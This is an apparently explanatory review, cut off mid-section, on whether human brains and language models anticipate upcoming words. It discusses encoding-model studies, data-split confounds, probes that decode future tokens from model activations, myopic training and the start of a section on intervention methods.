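Schönmann and colleagues suggest counting pre-onset encoding as evidence of prediction only if brain activity contains more information about the next word than the sound of the speech does. Their MEG recordings didn't meet this standard, but they think that less noisy ECoG recordings might. A fair comparison would have to account for the noise in brain recordings and for listeners remembering more of the story than the last few sounds.

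Researchers could also choose parts of a story where the earlier sound gives no clue to the next word, or write sentences in which neighbouring words are less closely related. Writing new sentences would make the method more like the controlled experiments, but the language would be somewhat less natural.

Antonello (2026), commenting on the dispute in *Language Models*, calls the explanation based on relationships between words the "mirage" pathway. He points out that encoding models measure correlations, however good the embeddings are, and calls for experiments that test causes directly. For prediction, an experiment could change what a listener expects while keeping the last several words the same. If two groups hear different openings to a story and then both hear "she went outside to fly a", one group might expect "kite" and the other "plane". Any difference in their brain activity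 before the next word could not come from the words they had just heard, but it could come from their memory of the opening.

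## Why model activations predict brain recordings

A model's activations predict brain activity more accurately after a word begins than before it. Relationships between neighbouring words, which critics argue produce pre-onset encoding, therefore can't be the whole explanation for why encoding models work. One possible reason is that the brain and the model develop similar representations because both predict the next word. Another is that a model has to learn a lot about language to predict words well, and any detailed description of language will predict brain activity.

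### The case for shared prediction

The best-known argument for shared prediction comes from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They used encoding models to test how well 43 language models, from static embeddings to large transformers, could predict three sets of brain recordings. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. The researchers therefore divided each result by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation the recordings allow:

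brain score = correlation between predicted and real activity ÷ noise ceiling

The best model was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which scored close to 100% of the ceiling on two sets of recordings and 32% on the third. The ceilings for the first two were correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17, so GPT-2 XL captured nearly all the predictable activity in those two sets, but this was only a small part of the total activity.

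Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was unrelated to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing shapes how the brain understands language. They also found that an untrained GPT-2 XL, with random parameters, scored about 51%, and suggested that the transformer's design might itself resemble the brain's.

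### Flawed data splits and simple confounds

These conclusions have not held up well on the original recordings, mainly because of how the researchers divided the data. They used shuffled splits, which put some sentences from a passage in the data for fitting the regression and others in the test data. Brain activity is similar from one moment to the next, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a regression can predict the response to a test sentence well just because it was fitted to the response to a neighbouring one. Contiguous splits avoid this by reserving whole passages for the test.

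*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with a baseline that contained no information about language. The baseline assigned similar numbers to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated numbers to different passages. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. With contiguous splits, it scored zero because nothing in it carried over to new passages, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

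With contiguous splits, contextual models that were better at predicting the next word did not reliably fit the brain better. The link between prediction and brain fit was significant only when the researchers included static embeddings, which are worse than contextual models at both predicting words and fitting the brain.

Hadidi and colleagues then tested how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simple features could explain. They used only the position of each word or sentence and, for the fMRI recordings, the number of words in each stretch of text. For one set, they added static GloVe embeddings.

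| Recordings | Simple description | Share of trained GPT-2 XL's success it explains |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading short passages | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% |
| ECoG, 5 people reading sentences | Position | Over 80% |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

Position and word rate, without GloVe, explained over 98% of the untrained GPT-2 XL's score in every set, so that score is poor evidence that the transformer's design resembles the brain's.

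The results for the trained model are harder to interpret. Activity at many electrodes rises as people read a sentence and build up its meaning, so a word's position may be a proxy for something linguistic. The regressions also used 1,600 numbers from each layer of GPT-2 XL with data from as few as 243 sentences, which may have put the model at a disadvantage against simple descriptions.

Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast studies, reviewed a preprint of this work in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined results from the 2021 study, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. Several other groups, including his own, had used contiguous splits or tested their regressions on new stories. Nastase also considered the three sets of recordings unusual because they had few participants and used mostly short, artificial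 texts. He pointed out that Caucheteux and King had found the link between next-word prediction and brain fit in fMRI recordings from about 100 people and MEG recordings from 95.

The published version limits its conclusions to the three sets of recordings. It reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled splits. It describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. The original argument for shared prediction has therefore lost most of its support, but the correlation may still hold in other recordings.

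A model's brain fit, meaning how well its activations predict brain recordings, also seems to depend on how far its training has progressed. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models through training and compared them with five sets of brain recordings. Brain fit levelled off early, as did the models' knowledge of grammar, which improved little after about 4 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. World knowledge and reasoning continued to improve without a matching gain in brain fit. The link between brain fit and next-word prediction also weakened once the models had surpassed human proficiency. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* (2026) reports that the difference in fit between the left and right hemispheres emerges as models learn grammar.

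The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it fits brain recordings fades as models improve. This might suggest that shared prediction isn't the only reason for the fit, but it doesn't rule out shared prediction, because a model that predicts words better than people can is no longer making human predictions. Duan, Wang and Cai (2026) propose in *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network* that different brain areas match models best at different stages of training. If so, a single trend would be misleading.

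### Features that are useful for many tasks

Even where the correlation holds, it may not mean that the brain predicts words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) used fMRI recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They compared the recordings with 97 sets of activations or embeddings from programs built for various purposes, including predicting words, labelling parts of speech and translating. Sets that were better for predicting the next word also tended to fit the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.85.

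They then measured how generally useful each set was by compressing its information about words into 20 numbers and testing how well these predicted the other 96 sets. This measure correlated with brain fit at 0.86, slightly but not significantly higher than next-word prediction did. A third measure, how well each set predicted the activations of an English-to-German translation program, correlated with brain fit at 0.78. None of the participants spoke fluent German, so they were presumably not translating what they heard, and such correlations therefore don't reveal the brain's goals.

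A simpler explanation is that some features of language are useful for many purposes. The facts that "kite" is a noun and names a light flying toy would help a program translate the word or predict what comes next. They would also help a regression predict the brain's response to "kite", if the brain represents any of them. The model and the brain could therefore have acquired some of the same information for different reasons.

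The three measures are too closely related for correlations to show which one matters, so Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word. If the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers can't. But in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the ninth fitted brain activity best, and adding the twelfth did not improve the fit anywhere in the cortex.

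One possible reply is that the last layer is specialised for predicting exact tokens, while people often seem to expect a more general meaning. A brain that expected "something light that flies" might resemble a middle layer more than the last one. Antonello and Huth find this kind of prediction plausible but say its supporters need to define it precisely enough to test. Another possible reply is that fMRI may be too slow to detect predictions. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used the faster ECoG recordings of the podcast and found that GPT-2 XL's early and late layers contained information about brain activity that its best middle layer lacked, though that information need not be a prediction.

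Antonello and Huth argue that a good fit would be likely whether or not the brain predicts upcoming words. Their explanation doesn't imply that any large set of numbers would fit equally well. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations with fMRI are specific to models trained on human language, and that they remain after researchers reduce the number of dimensions.

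### Separating next-word prediction from other information

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to hold next-word prediction constant and see whether anything else contributed to the fit. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book, and changed three versions of GPT-2 in two ways:

- Scrambling: they shuffled the words in each 20-word stretch before giving it to the model. "Harry throws the broom" and "the broom throws Harry" contain the same words, so this keeps information about individual words but disrupts information about how they combine.
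- Tuning: they trained the model further on other parts of the chapter, which improved its predictions for the part they tested.

Scrambling makes the brain fit worse, but it also makes next-word prediction worse, so on its own it can't separate the two. Merlin and Toneva therefore compared how much scrambling reduced the brain fit of the tuned and original models:

remaining effect = (tuned − tuned with scrambling) − (original − original with scrambling)

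Each term measures how well a model's activations predict brain recordings. Information about individual words cancels out because both terms in each bracket use the same words. To cancel out next-word prediction, the comparison uses a stage of tuning at which scrambling reduced the two models' next-word prediction performance by about the same amount. Anything left over should come from other information, such as who is throwing what.

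The remaining effect was positive in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, for all three versions of GPT-2. The tuned model predicted words better from scrambled text than the original did from normal text, but it fitted the brain recordings worse. This is a more direct sign that a model can predict words better without fitting the brain better.

The evidence is limited because the eight participants varied so much that statistical significance was hard to reach, and the effect was smaller in the larger models. The subtraction also assumes that brain fit rises linearly with next-word prediction. The correlation between them was 0.61, so the subtraction may not have fully removed the effect of prediction. All the models were also trained to predict words. Merlin and Toneva note that this training may be enough to produce the features that fit the brain, even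 if accurate prediction isn't what makes them fit.

Other work also shows that a model's fit to brain activity can change without a similar change in its next-word prediction. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to fit brain activity poorly while still performing well at language modelling. Merlin and Toneva cite an earlier study in which training models to summarise stories improved their brain fit but not their next-word prediction.

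### Whether brains and models process words in the same order

A transformer processes a word through a series of layers, while the brain processes it over several hundred milliseconds. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues tested whether the order of the layers corresponds to the order of the brain's activity. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they found the time at which its activations best predicted the podcast listeners' brain activity. They focused on the 1,709 words that were GPT-2 XL's top guess.

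Deeper model layers best matched later brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it best fit the recordings was 0.85. The correlation was above 0.9 in two temporal areas, but the layers followed no clear order in an area near the early auditory cortex. Goldstein and colleagues found a similar order with Llama 2.

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, extended the test to 22 models. They used MEG recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and ran the regression in the other direction, from brain activity to model activations. Averaged over nine recent or well-known models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99. It also appeared in models that aren't transformers, but not in untrained ones. Its strength depended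 on the model's size and on how much earlier text the model received:

| Model and condition | Correlation between layer depth and time |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2, no earlier context | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2, 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, most predictable quarter of words | 0.92 |
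| Llama 3, least predictable quarter of words | 0.83 |

Most of the benefit of context came from the first 50 words. Raugel and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models fitted brain recordings better overall, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict fit once they compared the same number of units from each model. The number of features doesn't easily explain the difference, because Raugel and colleagues also reduced every model's activations to 50 numbers per layer. The two teams used different recordings and selected features differently.

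The high correlations make the correspondence look more exact than it is. Each layer adds an update to the previous layer's activations, so neighbouring layers are similar and don't provide independent evidence. Raugel and colleagues also calculated each correlation from only nine layers. A gradual shift from earlier to later times would produce a correlation near 1 even if the brain and the model were doing quite different things at each step.

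A shared order would suggest that both systems start with information about the word itself and then combine it with the context. This would explain why the order disappears when the model has no context. But the order could arise without anticipation, because a listener who had not expected "kite" would still have to recognise the word before relating it to the breeze and the boy. The order was similar for predictable and unpredictable words, and Raugel and colleagues conclude that predictability alone doesn't explain it. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the layers fit best about 150 milliseconds after the word began, on average, so the result mostly concerns how the brain processes a word it is already hearing.

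The order could even arise partly from the speech itself. A model's later layers contain more information about the next word, and 350 milliseconds after one word begins, a podcast listener is often hearing the next. Later layers might therefore match later brain activity because the next word has arrived. The lack of a clear order near the auditory cortex is some evidence against this explanation. A better test would repeat the analysis with the sound of the speech instead of brain activity, as Schönmann and colleagues did for pre-onset encoding.

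Finding the same order before the word is heard would be better evidence of anticipation. If the brain and the model prepared for "kite" through the same steps, successive layers might match successive stages of brain activity while the listener was still hearing "fly a". Such a test would also have to rule out the earlier words as the cause of the match.

### How a linear fit can succeed without a shared code

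Most of these studies rely on linear regression, which can stretch, shrink, combine or ignore any of the model's numbers to match the brain. As a result, a perfect fit is possible even when the two systems organise information differently. Suppose that a model and a brain area each represent only two facts about a word, whether it names something that flies and whether it names a toy:

| Word | Flies? | Toy? | Model's activations | Brain activity |
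|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kite | Yes | Yes | 10, 1 | 1, 10 |
| Plane | Yes | No | 10, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Doll | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 10 |

A regression can predict brain activity perfectly from a model's activations even if different words are similar in the two systems. Suppose the model represents each word with two numbers. "Kite" differs from "plane" by 1, in the second number only, and from "doll" by 10, in the first number only, so "kite" is closer to "plane". Suppose the brain represents each word with the same two numbers, but with the first multiplied by 0.1 and the second by 10. There, "kite" is 10 away from "plane" and 1 away from "doll", so it is closer to "doll". The regression can still predict the brain activity from the model because it can learn the two multipliers.

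The regression can also fit well when the brain area lacks some of the model's information. If the brain area represented only whether something flies, the regression would give the model's second number zero weight and still fit perfectly. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers at each layer, and a good fit may depend on only some of them. *Back to the Feature* objects to summarising the fit in a single score because the score doesn't show which dimensions produce it. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) argue that whether a high score supports a claim of shared computation also depends on which part of the brain activity the model predicts.

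This flexibility makes it difficult to identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this with 20 vision models fitted to people's judgments of which picture in a set was the odd one out. The researchers generated artificial judgments from one model at a time, then fitted all 20 to those judgments. The model that had generated the data came first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments. The results may differ for language and brain recordings, but studies of them use the same kind of flexible fit, usually with far less data.

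A stricter test is whether a model that resembles one brain area also resembles other areas to the same degree that this area does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applied this test to vision and found that the pattern of similarities between areas was very stable from person to person, but even the best-fitting models often failed to reproduce it. Some models that fit an area equally well differed sharply on this test.

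*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) included a similar test for language among four requirements. A model's activations had to predict brain activity better than strict controls, such as the same activations shifted in time. They also had to reproduce the patterns found between brains. Removing a certain kind of information had to worsen predictions especially for the matching brain areas. The fit had to be reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings. No model met any of the four requirements on recordings from three datasets, including the podcast. Models predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none of these results survived the strict controls.

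Jia checked that the tests could succeed by adding an artificial signal and by comparing brain recordings with one another. However, the comparison between podcast listeners failed the test of patterns, so a model's failure on that test would mean little for the podcast recordings. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons produced a positive correlation between predicted and real activity, although other researchers have reliably predicted activity in the podcast recordings. The analysis may therefore have been poor at detecting what the models have in common with the brain. Jia concludes that prediction scores are not enough to show that language models align with brains, but does not rule out that they can.

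## Future words decoded from a model's activations

Researchers can record a language model's activations exactly, at every layer and every word, which nobody can do with a brain. This lets them test whether a model's state at "fly" contains lookahead, meaning information about words beyond the next one, such as "kite". Several studies have found lookahead, but most do not establish why it is there or whether the model uses it.

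### Later words from a single position

In *Future Lens*, an early demonstration, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used activations from one layer of GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) at one position to try to recover several of the tokens the model would produce next. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Its activations at "in" have to favour "New", the next token, but they need not contain anything about "York" or "City".

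They compared three methods:

- Linear probes predicted the later token directly, or predicted GPT-J's last-layer activations at the later position, which GPT-J's own final step then converted into a token.
- Transplants with a fixed prompt moved the activations into an unrelated text. GPT-J processed a phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", but with the activations at its last position replaced by those from "in". If GPT-J then produced "New York City", the information must have come from the transplant.
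- Transplants with a learned prompt replaced the phrase with ten vectors, which the researchers had trained to bring out the later tokens.

The learned prompt worked best, recovering the second token ("York" in the example) a little over 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear probes and 20% for both the fixed prompts and a simple bigram count. It was most accurate with activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer. For names made up of several tokens, accuracy fell slowly with distance, from 44% for the second token to 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth.

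These figures probably overstate how much a single position contains about later tokens. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method recovered the second token 95% of the time when GPT-J's confidence in the next token was above 90%, but only 26% of the time when it was below 30%. The transplant tests also supplied the tokens in between. When GPT-J had to produce "York", it had already received "New", so it could combine that word with vague information about an American location. The linear probes did not receive the intervening tokens, and they did only slightly better than the bigram count.

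Transplanting the activations into a new context shows that GPT-J can turn them into later words there, but not that it relied on them in the original sentence, where "Madison Square Garden" was still available through attention at every later step.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways that training a model to predict the next token could produce lookahead, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at "fly" that doesn't help it predict "a" but will help it predict "kite" later. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps most with "a" also happens to help with "kite". For instance, the model might represent the boy's activity to predict that a noun phrase comes next, and the same information would then help it predict "kite". A probe could find information about "kite"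 in either case.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In training, each position has a loss, which is the surprisal of the token that actually came next. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to reduce the total loss. Because later positions use attention to draw on earlier ones, the calculation at "fly" affects the loss for "kite" as well as the loss for "a". The full gradient adds up all these effects:

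gradient = sum, over every position *i* and every position *j* from *i* onwards, of the effect of the calculation at *i* on the loss at *j*

Ordinary training therefore rewards the calculation at "fly" for being useful later. Myopic training keeps only the terms in which *i* and *j* are the same. A myopic model can still use attention to look back at "breezy" and "boy", but nothing in its training encourages an earlier position to prepare for a later one. It can leave breadcrumbs but has no incentive to pre-cache. The myopia gap measures how much this costs:

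myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training reaches the intended solution, in which each position serves only its own prediction. The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum and some other regular properties. Real neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions, so the experiments have to show how well the method works in practice.

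#### An artificial task that rewards preparation

They first tested a task in which preparation should clearly help. At each position *n*, a small two-layer transformer received a random number *x*ₙ and a signal indicating which of two rules to apply. With probability *p*, the correct answer was the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Otherwise it was *x*ₙ. The model doesn't need sin(10*x*ₙ) at position *n*, but if it computes each sine as the number arrives, it only has to add ten stored values later instead of computing ten sines at once.

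The table gives the loss for four values of *p*, divided by *p* to make the rows comparable. A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26.

| *p* | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Ordinary model | Myopic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when the model usually wouldn't need the result. The myopic models did little better than always outputting zero. Linear probes could read sin(10*x*ₙ) from the ordinary model after its first layer. The probes couldn't have computed it, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear correlation, so the transformer must have computed it.

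The task also shows that pre-caching does not require prediction. The numbers were random, so the model could not have predicted the next one. It stored information for later calculations, which is different from representing "kite" before the word appears.

#### Natural text

With ordinary English, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

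| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12 nats per token, or about 0.17 bits. Removing all information from earlier positions raised the loss by 2.05 nats, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there was little earlier computation to draw on, but worse after that.

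The gap could be small even if the ordinary model sacrifices a lot of accuracy on the next token to do better on later ones. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model only to predict the next token, using earlier activations from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so the sacrifice seems to raise the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does with natural text.

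When they repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest. But they started from Pythia models that had ordinary training. Part of the gap may therefore come from disrupting what the models had already learned, and larger models may have had more to disrupt. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which is too short for much preparation over longer distances. Today's leading models are far larger, and these experiments don't show how much those models pre-cache.

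### Properties of a whole response

Other researchers have looked for information about text much further ahead. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had produced any of its response. The probes predicted six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
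- which animal the model would add to a story
- which answer it would choose after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would take the factually correct side on a statement

The study tested four families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with and without further training to follow instructions. The probes did better than chance on all six properties and kept some of their accuracy on new datasets, such as a different collection of maths problems. Within each family, larger models generally gave better results.

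A prompt reveals a lot about the response to it, so these results may not show what Dong and colleagues call response planning. A probe could detect that a maths problem is hard and predict a long solution, even if the model had not planned one. Testing the probe on new problems doesn't rule this out, since hard problems need more steps in any dataset. For properties such as the choice of animal, Dong and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing. A stricter test would compare them with an equally flexible program given only the words of the prompt.

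They also prompted the models to estimate the length of their own responses. Estimates from the models without instruction training barely correlated with the real lengths, and those from the other models were only slightly better. The probes were much more accurate, so a model's activations can contain information that the model cannot report.

For two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, the researchers also applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest the models start with an overall plan, then concentrate on individual words, and finally return to the plan. But they trained these probes at the end of the prompt, so accuracy would also fall if the model kept the information in a different form while writing. The same ambiguity arises in brain recordings, where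 a regression fitted at one moment often fails at another. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences the response.

### The topic of the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph from the activations of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) at the preceding paragraph break. They used two methods. The first transplanted the activations into a blank text and had Llama continue it. The second used a linear map to convert the activations into an embedding of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turned into text. For comparison, Llama also generated paragraphs from a blank text alone, from the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and from all the preceding text.

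| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Similarity to the real one | Same or related subject | Shares some supporting details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank text | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First 5 tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First 10 tokens of the real paragraph | – | 51% | – |
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to an embedding | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

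Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations at the break carry about as much information about the coming paragraph as five of its tokens. Both methods recovered the subject more often than the details, which is a little like the evidence that people anticipate a word's general meaning more reliably than its form. But the size of this gap depended heavily on the method, so it may reflect how the researchers decoded the text. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt was less successful, and rarely recovered more than the general subject.

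Pochinkov and colleagues used transplants to find out when the next topic appears in the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. In one example, the text moved from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity between the reconstructed text and the second topic was 0.12 before the break between topics, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe Gemma as relatively myopic.

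Breadcrumbs would produce this pattern. At the paragraph break, the new topic is useful for predicting the next token. Before the break, it would be useful only for later tokens, and little of it was detectable. However, the transplant method may miss some information at the earlier positions. Activations from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will tend to make Gemma finish that sentence, even if they also contain a trace of the next topic.

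### How the task affects lookahead

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how quickly information about later tokens fades with distance. They avoided probes, because a probe's accuracy depends partly on its own design. Instead, they compressed a model's activations for the whole text so far into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for its last-layer activations at a later position. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

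mutual information = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log [P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) P(*b*))], summed over all pairs of codes *a* and *b*

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. The mutual information between its activations and the token ten positions ahead was about a fifth of the value for the next token. In the second, the model was given a list of the connections in a network and had to find a path between two points. Information about later steps stayed high, and on short paths the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also point out that the list of connections leaves less uncertainty about the last step.

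In a further test, each network had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model produced one correct path, its earlier activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. The ratio of the two was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. The test is a useful control because the paths had no intermediate points in common. The result suggests that the model represented more than one way to continue, as the graded view of human prediction proposes for readers.

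Mutual information has the same limitation as a probe. It can show that earlier activations are related to later ones, but the relationship may come entirely from the text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

Ordinary training may not teach models all the lookahead that would be useful. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to run several extra steps before choosing some tokens, and to use those steps to predict the tokens that follow. This raised accuracy on standard Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%. Accuracy stayed at 12.5% when a model had the extra steps but wasn't trained to use them to predict later tokens, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a Sudoku, a number that looks acceptable now may make a later square impossible, whereas a writer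 who has just written "fly a" has many good ways to continue.

### Straighter paths through the layers

A model could also make later words easier to predict through the way its activations change from word to word. If they moved in a straight line, one could estimate the next set by continuing in the same direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko tested whether models learn to do this in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (2023). At a given layer, they subtracted each word's activations from the next word's, which gives the direction and size of each step. They then measured the angle between successive steps:

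step *k* = activations at word *k* + 1 − activations at word *k*

angle = arccos[(step *k* · step *k* + 1) ÷ (length of step *k* × length of step *k* + 1)]

An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight ahead, and 180 degrees means it turns back. Across 8,408 sentences, the average angle in GPT-2 XL fell by about 8 degrees from the first layer to deeper ones. It hardly changed in an untrained model, and it fell more in larger models and in models trained on more text. Sentences generated by GPT-2 XL followed straighter paths than real ones. In the middle layers, sentences with straighter paths had lower surprisal, though the correlation was weak.

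*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports similar straightening in Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. The straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25, decreased in the final layers, and was weaker for random text.

The paths are still far from straight. The average angles in Hosseini and Fedorenko's models were mostly between 110 and 120 degrees, so each step partly reversed the one before, and continuing in a straight line would be a poor way to predict the next word. Three unrelated vectors of equal length in a space with many dimensions would give an angle of about 120 degrees. A fall of 8 degrees could mean only that neighbouring words have more similar activations than words further apart, perhaps because they share more context.

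*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also argues against the idea that models extrapolate in this way. At the layer used for prediction, the direction of one step barely predicted the direction of the next. Yet words that pushed the activations off their recent path were harder for people to process, even after accounting for surprisal. The paper suggests that the paths reflect the continuity of human writing, which models learn from their training text but don't use in their calculations. If so, the activations contain something relevant to human readers that has no comparable role in the model.

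### When a readable future is not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to treating decodable information as evidence of planning. They imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on its activations at "4" could predict 6, 8, 10 and many later numbers. The probe can do this because it has learned the pattern itself, while the model only has to add two each time and needs no representation of 10 until it gets there.

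Language is less regular than counting, but a probe can still predict "kite" from traces of "breezy" and "fly" in the model's activations. Decoding "kite" therefore does not by itself show that the model already represents that word. Pre-onset encoding in brain recordings has the same weakness.

The problem is especially clear in language models because their activations depend only on the text so far and the model's fixed parameters. Any information about "kite" in the activations at "fly" could, in principle, be worked out from the text so far. A probe can therefore only show that the model has put this information into a form that is easy to read. Researchers need to compare the activations with a simpler description of the same words to show even this.

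The two fields have developed different controls:

| Possible error | Controls in models | Controls in brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Related words make the future predictable | Compare the probe with word-pair counts, or with text generated from a few revealed tokens | Delete repeated word pairs, remove what earlier words predict, or run the same regression on the sound of the speech |
| The analysis does the calculation itself | Probe for something that a linear probe can't compute from the input | Test whether the next word improves a regression that already includes the current one |
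| The result depends on particular texts | Test the probe on a different dataset | Test the regression on new passages |
| The information has no function | Block the gradient from later losses, or alter the activations | No equally precise method |

The control that uses the sound of speech is stricter than most controls in the model studies, because it repeats the whole analysis on a signal that can't predict. Similar controls for models would be to train the same probe on static embeddings of the preceding words, or on the activations of a myopically trained model. Myopic training doesn't reward pre-caching, so any later words the probe recovered from such a model would have to come from breadcrumbs or from the probe's own inferences.

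Neither control would show whether the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning without backward planning, because the representation probably has no effect on "is", the natural next word whatever the capital is called.

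## Interventions on the words a model plans to write

A probe can detect a representation of "kite", but researchers have to change that representation to find out whether the model uses it. They alter some activations at one point in the text, let the model continue, and compare the result with what it writes without the change. If weakening the representation at "fly" stops the model from writing "kite" two words later, the representation was helping to produce the word.

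Hanna and Ameisen found a case where decoding worked but intervention mostly failed. They repeated a test by Dong and colleagues, in which a probe uses a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict which animal the model will add to a story. The probe did well on several models, including one that Dong and colleagues had used. Hanna and Ameisen then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from the other, at every layer. The story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so it may have relied on information stored there.

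Interventions can mislead too. Suppressing a representation tests whether the model's normal output depends on it, but the model may have another way to produce the same word. Injecting a representation tests whether it can cause the model to produce a word, but it may do so through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Either intervention can also push the activations so far from their usual values that the model writes nonsense. The best studies therefore use both, and check that changing random features has no similar effect.

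### How transcoders and feature circuits work

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can rarely find one that stands for "kite" and switch it off. A transcoder is a separate, simpler network that breaks a layer's activity down into features that are easier to label. Researchers build and use one in four steps:

1. They record what goes into a layer's feed-forward step, and the update that comes out, over as many as billions of tokens.
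2. They train the transcoder to produce the same update from the same input by way of a very long list of features. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features at each layer.
3. During training, they penalise feature activity, so that most features are zero at any given word.
4. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens it makes more likely.

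The transcoder does two calculations:

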